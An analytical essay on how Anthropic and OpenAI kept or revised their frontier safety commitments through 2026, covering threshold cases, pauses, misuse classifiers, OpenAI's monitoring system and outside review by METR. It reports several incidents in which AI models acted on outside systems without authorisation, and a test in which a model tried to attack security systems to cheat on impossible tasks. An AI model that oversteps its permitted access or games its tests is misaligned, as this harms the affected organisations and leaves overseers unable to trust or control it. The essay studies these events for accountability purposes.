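Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic chose the best of three options. It could have kept its commitment to pause and followed through, though the company believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and later used the escape clause. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and added other measures, which it did. They prefer this third option because they think honesty about a company's constraints is better than a promise it will not keep.

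Many critics accept this comparison. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he says showed more integrity than silently breaking the commitment later or changing the policy just before a release, but he denies that the announcement settles the matter. Williams and Freund compare the options Anthropic had in 2026, by which time some people had already acted on the promise. Openly admitting that a promise won't be kept is better than hiding it, but it doesn't cancel the obligation to those people.

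Anthropic owed those people timely notice. Thomas says staff could read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the next month. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment. Someone who took a job at the company that summer, or defended it to a sceptical friend, would have wanted to know that the person leading work on the policy hoped to remove that commitment.

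Anthropic has a partial defence. The changes were only a proposal until the board approved them, and a company cannot announce every draft. Mowshowitz says an unnamed source confirmed to him that the board approved them only "very recently". But Anthropic could have told readers that it was reconsidering how binding the policy should be, without saying what it would decide.

The company also owed people an honest account of what it had led them to believe. Karnofsky and Thomas have largely given one, but only for themselves, and Kaplan's denial of a U-turn counts against the company having done so. Compensating people is harder, because nobody can give back the years someone spent at a company on a mistaken understanding. Whether a misleading statement about safety also has legal consequences depends on the law and on who relied on the statement.

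### Reputation as the penalty

No outside body could make Anthropic keep its pause commitment, so the main penalty for dropping it was lost trust. This penalty is somewhat like the one facing the buyer in Schelling's example who makes bets with many people at once. Thousands of employees, journalists, officials and customers each decide how much to trust a company, and it cannot pay them all to overlook a broken commitment.

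The penalty is limited because only people who believed the promise can withdraw their trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. The penalty also falls mainly on companies that make promises. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people concerned about safety were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. If that is right, other companies may conclude that it is safer to promise little.

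The anger was also too small to stop the revision. Anthropic's leaders must have expected some of it, and they went ahead. They may have judged that keeping the commitment would hurt the company more, or that the new policy was better for safety whatever the reaction.

Karnofsky regretted that people saw the old policy as a set of hard commitments, and treated this as a further reason to change it. Mowshowitz objected that people's anger was "exactly the enforcement mechanism". If a company can cite people's disappointment as a reason to stop making commitments, that disappointment encourages the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

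Observers can also reward a company with trust. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November might eventually qualify, depending on how long it lasts and what it costs.

### Which revisions to penalise

Karnofsky wants people to criticise loosening a framework only if the change is wrong on the merits. Habryka and Mowshowitz think a company should face some penalty for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right.

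In the worked example of a company that has promised to pause, pausing for a real danger left the company a net 6 worse off, so a penalty of 8 for revising made it pause. Suppose that outsiders penalise only wrong revisions and can always recognise them. The company then pauses for real dangers and revises without penalty after false alarms, for an average value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is better than the 4.6 when outsiders penalise every revision.

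Now suppose the company can persuade outsiders half the time that a wrong revision was right. It expects a penalty of only 4, so it revises even when the danger is real, and the average falls to 0.7 × −4 = −2.8. The penalty would have to exceed 12 to make the company pause again. Karnofsky's approach is therefore better if outsiders are good judges, and much worse if a company can persuade them that its wrong revisions were right. Since outsiders usually see only the evidence a company publishes, some penalty for every loosening seems wise.

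How people judge revisions also affects what companies promise next. If people judge revisions only on their merits, companies can make impressive promises and expect to find a good argument for dropping them. Penalising every loosening makes companies more careful about what they promise, which is partly the aim, but it can also lead them to make vague promises or to keep a bad rule and quietly reinterpret it. Penalising changes less when a company announces them early and explains them fully would reduce the temptation to hide them.

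Some of the argument has been about what counts as a commitment. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described version 3.0 as an attempt to learn which kinds of firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replied that nobody can learn this by making firm commitments, because commitments are not firm if the company is trying out different ones. When Thomas called Anthropic "committed" to its new Risk Reports, Habryka proposed "intending" instead. Thomas then offered "committed to under this policy", which is more informative than either because it makes clear that the duty lasts only as long as the policy does.

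Anthropic described its next pledge more cautiously. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He said Anthropic would do this "as an experiment", which makes clear that it is not a permanent promise. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how little the pledge offered. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous stretch of AI self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days.

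## What companies did when a threshold came close

When a company keeps a safety promise, it may have acted because of the promise, or it may have wanted to do the same thing anyway. To tell which, one has to estimate what the company gave up by keeping the promise and what it would have done without one. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reached or came close to thresholds in their frameworks. Both also slowed down when no threshold clearly required it, which gives some idea of how they behave without a rule.

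### Anthropic's weapons safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had no proof that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out.

Anthropic had started designing the safeguards well before it needed them. In October 2024, it published what it called a non-binding plan with four layers of protection against misuse. First, it would vary access by customer, so that a vetted safety tester could use a model with looser settings. Second, classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen text, would check each request and the answer as it was being written, so that they could cut off a dangerous answer partway through. Third, other classifiers would review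 conversations afterwards, with a small, cheap model scanning everything and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Fourth, staff would look for new jailbreaks and respond quickly, for example by retraining the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of the classifiers. Volunteers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a jailbreak that worked on every question, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

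A company can bear costs of that size and still sell its best model. Anthropic might have built some of these safeguards anyway, because customers and regulators also dislike models that explain how to make weapons. But the policy probably made the work happen sooner and more thoroughly. Anthropic organised its 2024 plan around the ASL-3 requirements, and Karnofsky, who saw the work from inside the company, credits the policy with getting many teams to take part.

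Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the best evidence that a framework's public target can make a company do work it would otherwise postpone. It is weaker evidence that a framework can hold a company to a standard it finds hard to meet. Anthropic built safeguards to meet the misuse requirement, but eight days before the activation it amended the security requirement to exclude more kinds of insider, which made that requirement easier to meet.

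OpenAI responded similarly a month later, in June 2025. As its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. This case can't serve as a comparison, though, because OpenAI had a written rule of its own.

### The AI research threshold

The next threshold was harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below its lower AI research threshold and so needed no affirmative case, but admitted that the judgement had become more subjective than the company would like.

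Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This smaller duty partly avoided the problem because its trigger was easier to observe. People can disagree endlessly about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, but it is usually easier to tell whether one model is clearly more capable than another.

The burden on Anthropic was small, and the policy did not require the reports. Still, the policy gave Anthropic more reason to write them, because it contained a threshold that the company was struggling to rule out. The episode also fits Karnofsky's worry that staff feel pressure to find that a model has not crossed a line. But Anthropic would have reached the same finding if the model really was below the line, and a company trying to hide a crossing would be unlikely to have volunteered that it was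 unsure. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether Anthropic judged correctly.

Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished that threshold. In its stock-market filing of 10 November, it declared that its remaining, higher threshold had been met, but this had few automatic consequences. Anthropic must cover models that meet the threshold in its Risk Reports, with an outside review in some cases. It must delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors can all show that they have contained the risk.

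A clear lead looks unlikely, since Amodei wrote three weeks later that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic has also conceded that it will often lack the information to apply either condition.

Under the old policy, the same finding would have mattered much more because, by Karnofsky's account, it would have called for security against state-backed thieves and perhaps a pause of years. Anthropic removed that requirement in February and declared a similar threshold met less than nine months later. For anyone who thinks commitments should be hard to undo, this is the most important case in the record, because Anthropic dropped the requirement shortly before it would have applied, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Karnofsky could answer that the case also shows why the requirement had to go, since Anthropic could not have met it.

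It is also unclear how much the policy prompted the declaration. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has other reasons to tell investors about a development of this size.

### OpenAI and Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

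OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

By then OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. Its pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 both followed incidents in which its models acted on outside systems without authorisation. After the first, it stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on the models it intended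 to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

#### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. The detectors pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for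 about an hour after the system flags it.

Constantin described the 20% overhead as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because the figure applies only to monitored models. If a company is using 100 units of computing power and 30 of them run monitored models, monitoring adds 6 units, raising the total by 6%. That is still a substantial recurring expense, and OpenAI said it would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

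#### From designation to release

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the tests behind the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing attacks that exploit known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

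OpenAI also set out its evidence that Astra was safe to release. In its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

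OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would get it within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

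OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this broke the duty to halt depends on when the duty began and what ended it. On a lenient reading, the duty began only with the formal rating on 1 September, by which time OpenAI had described the safeguards it considered necessary. On a strict reading, it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out, and OpenAI should have halted until it had published a standard. *Path to Astra* says what the safeguards have to prevent but sets no minimum for how well they must work. The framework also contains no figure for judging whether a 91.5% refusal rate, combined with OpenAI's other defences, is good enough.

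The lenient reading is reasonable, because the framework applies the halt to models that have reached the threshold. But this reading lets OpenAI continue during the period when it doesn't know how dangerous the model is, and OpenAI controls how long that period lasts.

Much of the slowdown would probably have happened without the framework. The two-week pause followed the first incident, and a company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has obvious reasons to improve its security. The threshold had a smaller but still important effect. Before Astra itself had caused any known harm, the threshold led OpenAI to monitor all of the model's work with tools, suspend work that did not meet the new standard, and announce that the model might be Critical. After that announcement, OpenAI could not easily release the model without explaining what it had done about the danger.

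The Critical threshold was less effective at pushing OpenAI to act. OpenAI's framework left the required safeguards unspecified in April 2025 and still did not specify them nearly 16 months later. The company had strengthened its cyber defences with each release since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, but it had not been monitoring all its training and internal use of models with tools. The threat of a halt did not make OpenAI finish the work early, though it may have sped up the work once the threshold was near.

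### Slowing down without a threshold

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in late September and resumed on 1 October. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In the same period, the company held back a new version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

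OpenAI said it paused in response to its agents' conduct and would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause could also be read as compliance with OpenAI's framework, which requires adequate safeguards while the company develops a Critical model, but OpenAI did not present it that way.

Anthropic had also paused some training earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that, after incidents it disclosed in July, the company had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. In August, when OpenAI announced its slowdown, The Next Web had reported that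 Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. That statement may be compatible with the pause if Anthropic meant its overall pace, but people who relied on it would not have known that the company had interrupted part of its training that summer.

#### The six-week delay

The most striking case came on 30 November, nine months after Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. News headlines differed on what had been delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to the release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) refers to training. Amodei's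 essay confirms that the six weeks apply to pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused model launches as a separate practice.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models required a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The pause was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the pause if necessary.

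Anthropic paused for six weeks, partly for the reason given in the deleted clause, since both the pause and the clause concerned the protection of model weights. But the company chose the length of the pause itself and did not publish the standard it wanted to reach. Meeting the old requirement might have taken years, so the difference in time roughly measures what Anthropic gained by removing the clause, although a pause of years might have been a mistake.

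Observers disagree about how much the delay mattered. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. Lifland expected a much larger effect from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait. He estimated that if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

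Lifland's measure of the benefit to the public and Amodei's description of the loss to Anthropic could both be right, because a late product may lose sales even if the technology as a whole arrives at nearly the same time. But Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. The rise may have had other causes, but it does not suggest that shareholders saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

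Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the announcement might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Nobody outside the company can rule this out from the essay. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought this kind of deception unlikely because an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic's staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle. According to Nolan, the company had transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

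The delay is good evidence for those who favour flexible policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that events over the preceding few months, including how fast AI had advanced since the summer, had convinced him to slow down. Defenders of revision say a rule cannot respond to new evidence in this way. But Anthropic was also under unusual pressure. It had just sold shares to the public, protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses, so waiting put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have made the same choice if a rival had been pulling ahead.

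Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's overall record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes does not. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot see.

### Why the cases do not settle the dispute

The table gives a judgement of each case. The last column is the least certain, because it concerns events that did not happen.

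| Case | What the framework required | Cost to the company | Would it probably have done the same without the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Safeguards against weapons misuse and theft | Moderate: more computing power and some wrong refusals | Partly, but later and less thoroughly |
| Opus 4.6 found below the threshold, February 2026 | An affirmative case, if the model had crossed | Low | Probably not, since the threshold prompted the sabotage report |
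| Astra rated Critical, August and September 2026 | A halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Weeks of delay, plus monitoring | Much of it, because of the earlier incident |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Adequate safeguards during development | Under two weeks of training | Probably |
| Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met, November 2026 | Reporting, and a delay in two situations | Low so far | Perhaps, for the sake of investors |
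| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No automatic pause | Disputed | Yes, since it had dropped its pause commitment |

The pretraining delay and OpenAI's second pause support the case for flexibility, because both companies held back work when no written rule clearly required it. The early warning about Astra supports written thresholds, since OpenAI acted on test results before the model had done any known harm. The history of Anthropic's upper research threshold supports making such clauses hard to remove. Both sides can cite ASL-3 as evidence. Karnofsky sees it as an achievable target that motivated people, but his opponents can reply that those people were working to meet a requirement rather than an optional goal.

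The effect of a written commitment is hard to measure because no two companies have similar circumstances and models but differ in whether they made one. The nearest comparison is between OpenAI, which in 2026 kept its duty to halt, and Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment. Both slowed down for some weeks that autumn. This might mean that written commitments make little difference, that OpenAI's duty is too easy to satisfy, or that the incidents outweighed any effect the documents had. Comparing Anthropic with its own past is no easier, because its models, rivals and ownership all changed along with its policy.

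The promises that companies have kept so far are also weak evidence that their frameworks bind them. Suppose that a company bound by its framework would adopt a safeguard that places little burden on it 95% of the time, and a company that ignores its framework would do so 80% of the time for other reasons. Seeing the safeguard adopted should then multiply the odds that the company is bound by 95/80, or about 1.2. Five such cases would raise the odds by a factor of only about 2.4. Now suppose that a bound company would accept a year-long pause half the time, and an unbound one 5% of the time. A single such pause would multiply the odds by ten. No company has yet had to choose between a long pause and breaking its written commitment, so the record consists almost entirely of the less informative cases.

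The companies supplied most of the facts. They chose the tests, judged the results and decided what to publish. If a company quietly and wrongly concluded that a model was just below a threshold, the case would not appear in the record.

### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that AI companies began making to the US government in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers turned each commitment into detailed criteria and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed.

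OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That could mean that companies neglect the promises that cost the most to keep and are hardest for outsiders to check. But it could also reflect the scoring method, which relies on disclosure and so can't distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it but had good reasons not to publish the details.

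The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris the following February. By METR's count, at least a quarter missed that deadline. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably just by copying each other. However, the study measures the quality of the documents, so the scores don't show whether a company follows its framework or how carefully it behaves.

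The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes an index that grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the summer 2025 edition, its staff used public material and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies. Independent experts then graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades depend on the experts' own standards and cover practices the companies never promised, so a low grade does not show that a company broke its word. Answering the questionnaire can also help a company's grade, because it gives the experts more evidence to credit.

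All three approaches allow comparisons between companies, unlike the individual threshold cases. None of them can show that a promise caused the behaviour it describes. A careful company may both promise more and do more, and would then score highly even if its promises had no effect. A better test would follow the same companies over time and check whether their conduct changes when they add or remove a clause. Researchers could attempt this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's published versions, but for most clauses they would need internal information available only to the companies and the people they admit.

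## Company procedures and outside reviewers that make revision harder

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has weakened its safety policy without information that only the company has. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had procedures that gave directors, trustees, employees and outside evaluators some of this information. Most of these procedures make a change visible, which makes revision harder only if people react. For example, an employee who compares two versions of a policy can see that a pause clause has been removed and complain. A few procedures let someone refuse a change, as a director can by voting against it, and a refusal works even when nobody outside is paying attention.

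### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive cannot amend the Responsible Scaling Policy without the board's approval, whereas OpenAI's board has to choose to step in. The public sees only the revisions that Anthropic's directors approved, and can't tell whether they rejected others or sent drafts back. Directors also rely on the executives proposing a change for much of their information about it.

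Anthropic has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about amendments to its safety framework but does not need its approval. Trustees who opposed a revision could elect different directors later, but the change would probably have taken effect by then. Fortune reported in October 2026, after Anthropic filed to go public, that the trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can be amended.

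In version 3.2, Anthropic let the trust call for an external review of a Risk Report, gave it the power to approve the choice of reviewer, and promised it regular briefings. The trustees can therefore stop the company from picking a friendly reviewer, but they can't stop an amendment, even one that takes these powers away. They can veto a decision to go ahead with a model only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify it.

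Anthropic (2026) also gave the trustees the closing commentary in its *Public Benefit Report*, which it plans to publish every year. The trustees could use the commentary to criticise a revision, though it would appear in a report the company publishes.

### Published comparisons and changelogs

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a record of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect. This makes it harder to change the policy silently, but the company still doesn't have to give advance notice.

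Anthropic does not publish marked-up comparisons, or "redlines", for every revision. Its list of versions published up to May 2026 has redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which removed the fixed tests, the promise to define the next level's evaluations, and the pause commitment. A redline of a complete rewrite like 3.0 would be hard to read, but 2.1 has none either, even though the company called it a minor update.

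Readers can still compare the old and new texts themselves, and they need to, because the drafters decide what goes into a changelog. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have left out changes that weakened their commitments. A company could easily fix this by asking someone who did not draft the revision to write the changelog.

Comparing versions of a framework does not reveal when a company changes its practice but keeps its wording. Risk Reports help because Anthropic must report in each one any noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the last. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that the company disclosed in its August report, in which its classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

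### Staff who report violations

Employees can report possible violations of Anthropic's policy anonymously or by name. Version 3.0 of the policy requires Anthropic to offer them more than one recipient, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. The recipients for complaints about the officer must include a director. The company must investigate reports promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, it published a revised procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

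These reporting channels make a hidden breach riskier for the company, but they do little to make revision harder, because the company can't violate a clause once the board has properly deleted it. Another weakness is that one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes amendments, interprets ambiguous clauses, and receives complaints about breaches.

Staff who dislike a revision can object in public. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, in a way that discourages current or former employees from raising safety concerns. A later version of the policy could drop this promise, but former employees would be bound only if they signed a new agreement.

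About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer might have caught the evaluation that finished three days late in 2024, but would not have questioned the decision to double the interval between evaluations, because the review covers only compliance with the current rules.

### External review of Risk Reports

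Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report on a model above the AI research threshold if the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that too much is missing. Anthropic also expected employees who had read the full report to object if the public version concealed too much. Since version 3.4, the company has guaranteed fewer employees a copy, so fewer can object.

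Under version 3.0, the reviewer receives the report with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer says whether the reasoning is sound, whether the report contains enough information, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. Nobody working on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic or be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone there.

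External review comes late in the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust, and the reviewer receives it within a week after that. A critical review may embarrass the company, but it does not suspend the decision. Anthropic said it would try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust considered a report.

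Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, which makes a compulsory review much more likely. Before that, it had invited reviews voluntarily. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of the company's risk documents between October 2025 and November 2026. In one of them, METR (2026) judged five redactions individually. The August report also contains a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, but this does not replace an outside opinion.

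Reviewers can influence a company without being able to overrule it. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic's public version to follow.

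### What METR could establish in October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. They relied only on the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

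This was enough to test the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that the company had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

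The reviewers could not check the underlying evidence or look for problems that Anthropic had left out. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods missed a danger, a reviewer who saw only the report would probably miss it too.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions after receiving the company's comments. But readers might never hear of a review that the company had vetoed, so the published reviews could be the more favourable ones.

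METR had much better access for its next review, published on 5 November, because Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive non-public data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private and public reports differed. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private report was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

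Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

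The review was also slow. It appeared 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered, and by then METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A company could revise a threshold well before such a review was finished.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's findings, though it can still require narrow redactions.

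Evaluators with this access can look for evidence the company did not choose to show them. Even preparing material for an outsider can help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set they had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

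OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal during a revision, because evidence that a safeguard is failing is most useful before OpenAI decides whether to keep requiring it.

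Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for compulsory reviews exclude people with current relationships of this kind, but not friends.

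METR may be able to hire more people, as it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. He calls Anthropic's step voluntary and unilateral, and proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators.

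Access is also of limited use if a company's claims are vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. An evaluator would also struggle to verify whether OpenAI had kept its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks, because OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, and could report only which safeguards were in place.

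Of the devices in use, only approval or intervention by a board can stop a revision.

| Device | Who controls it | How it could end | Can it stop a revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by Anthropic's board | Directors, most of whom the trust elects | The board amends the policy | Yes |
| Intervention by OpenAI's board | Directors | OpenAI amends its framework | Yes, if the board steps in |
| Consultation with the trust | Trustees | Anthropic's board amends the policy | No |
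| The trust's approval of reports that rely on marginal risk | Trustees | Anthropic's board amends the policy | No, but it can stop a decision to proceed |
| The trust's powers over external review | Trustees | Anthropic's board amends the policy | No |
| Redlines and changelogs | The company | The company stops publishing them | No |
| Staff reporting channels | Executives and directors | Anthropic's board amends the policy | No |
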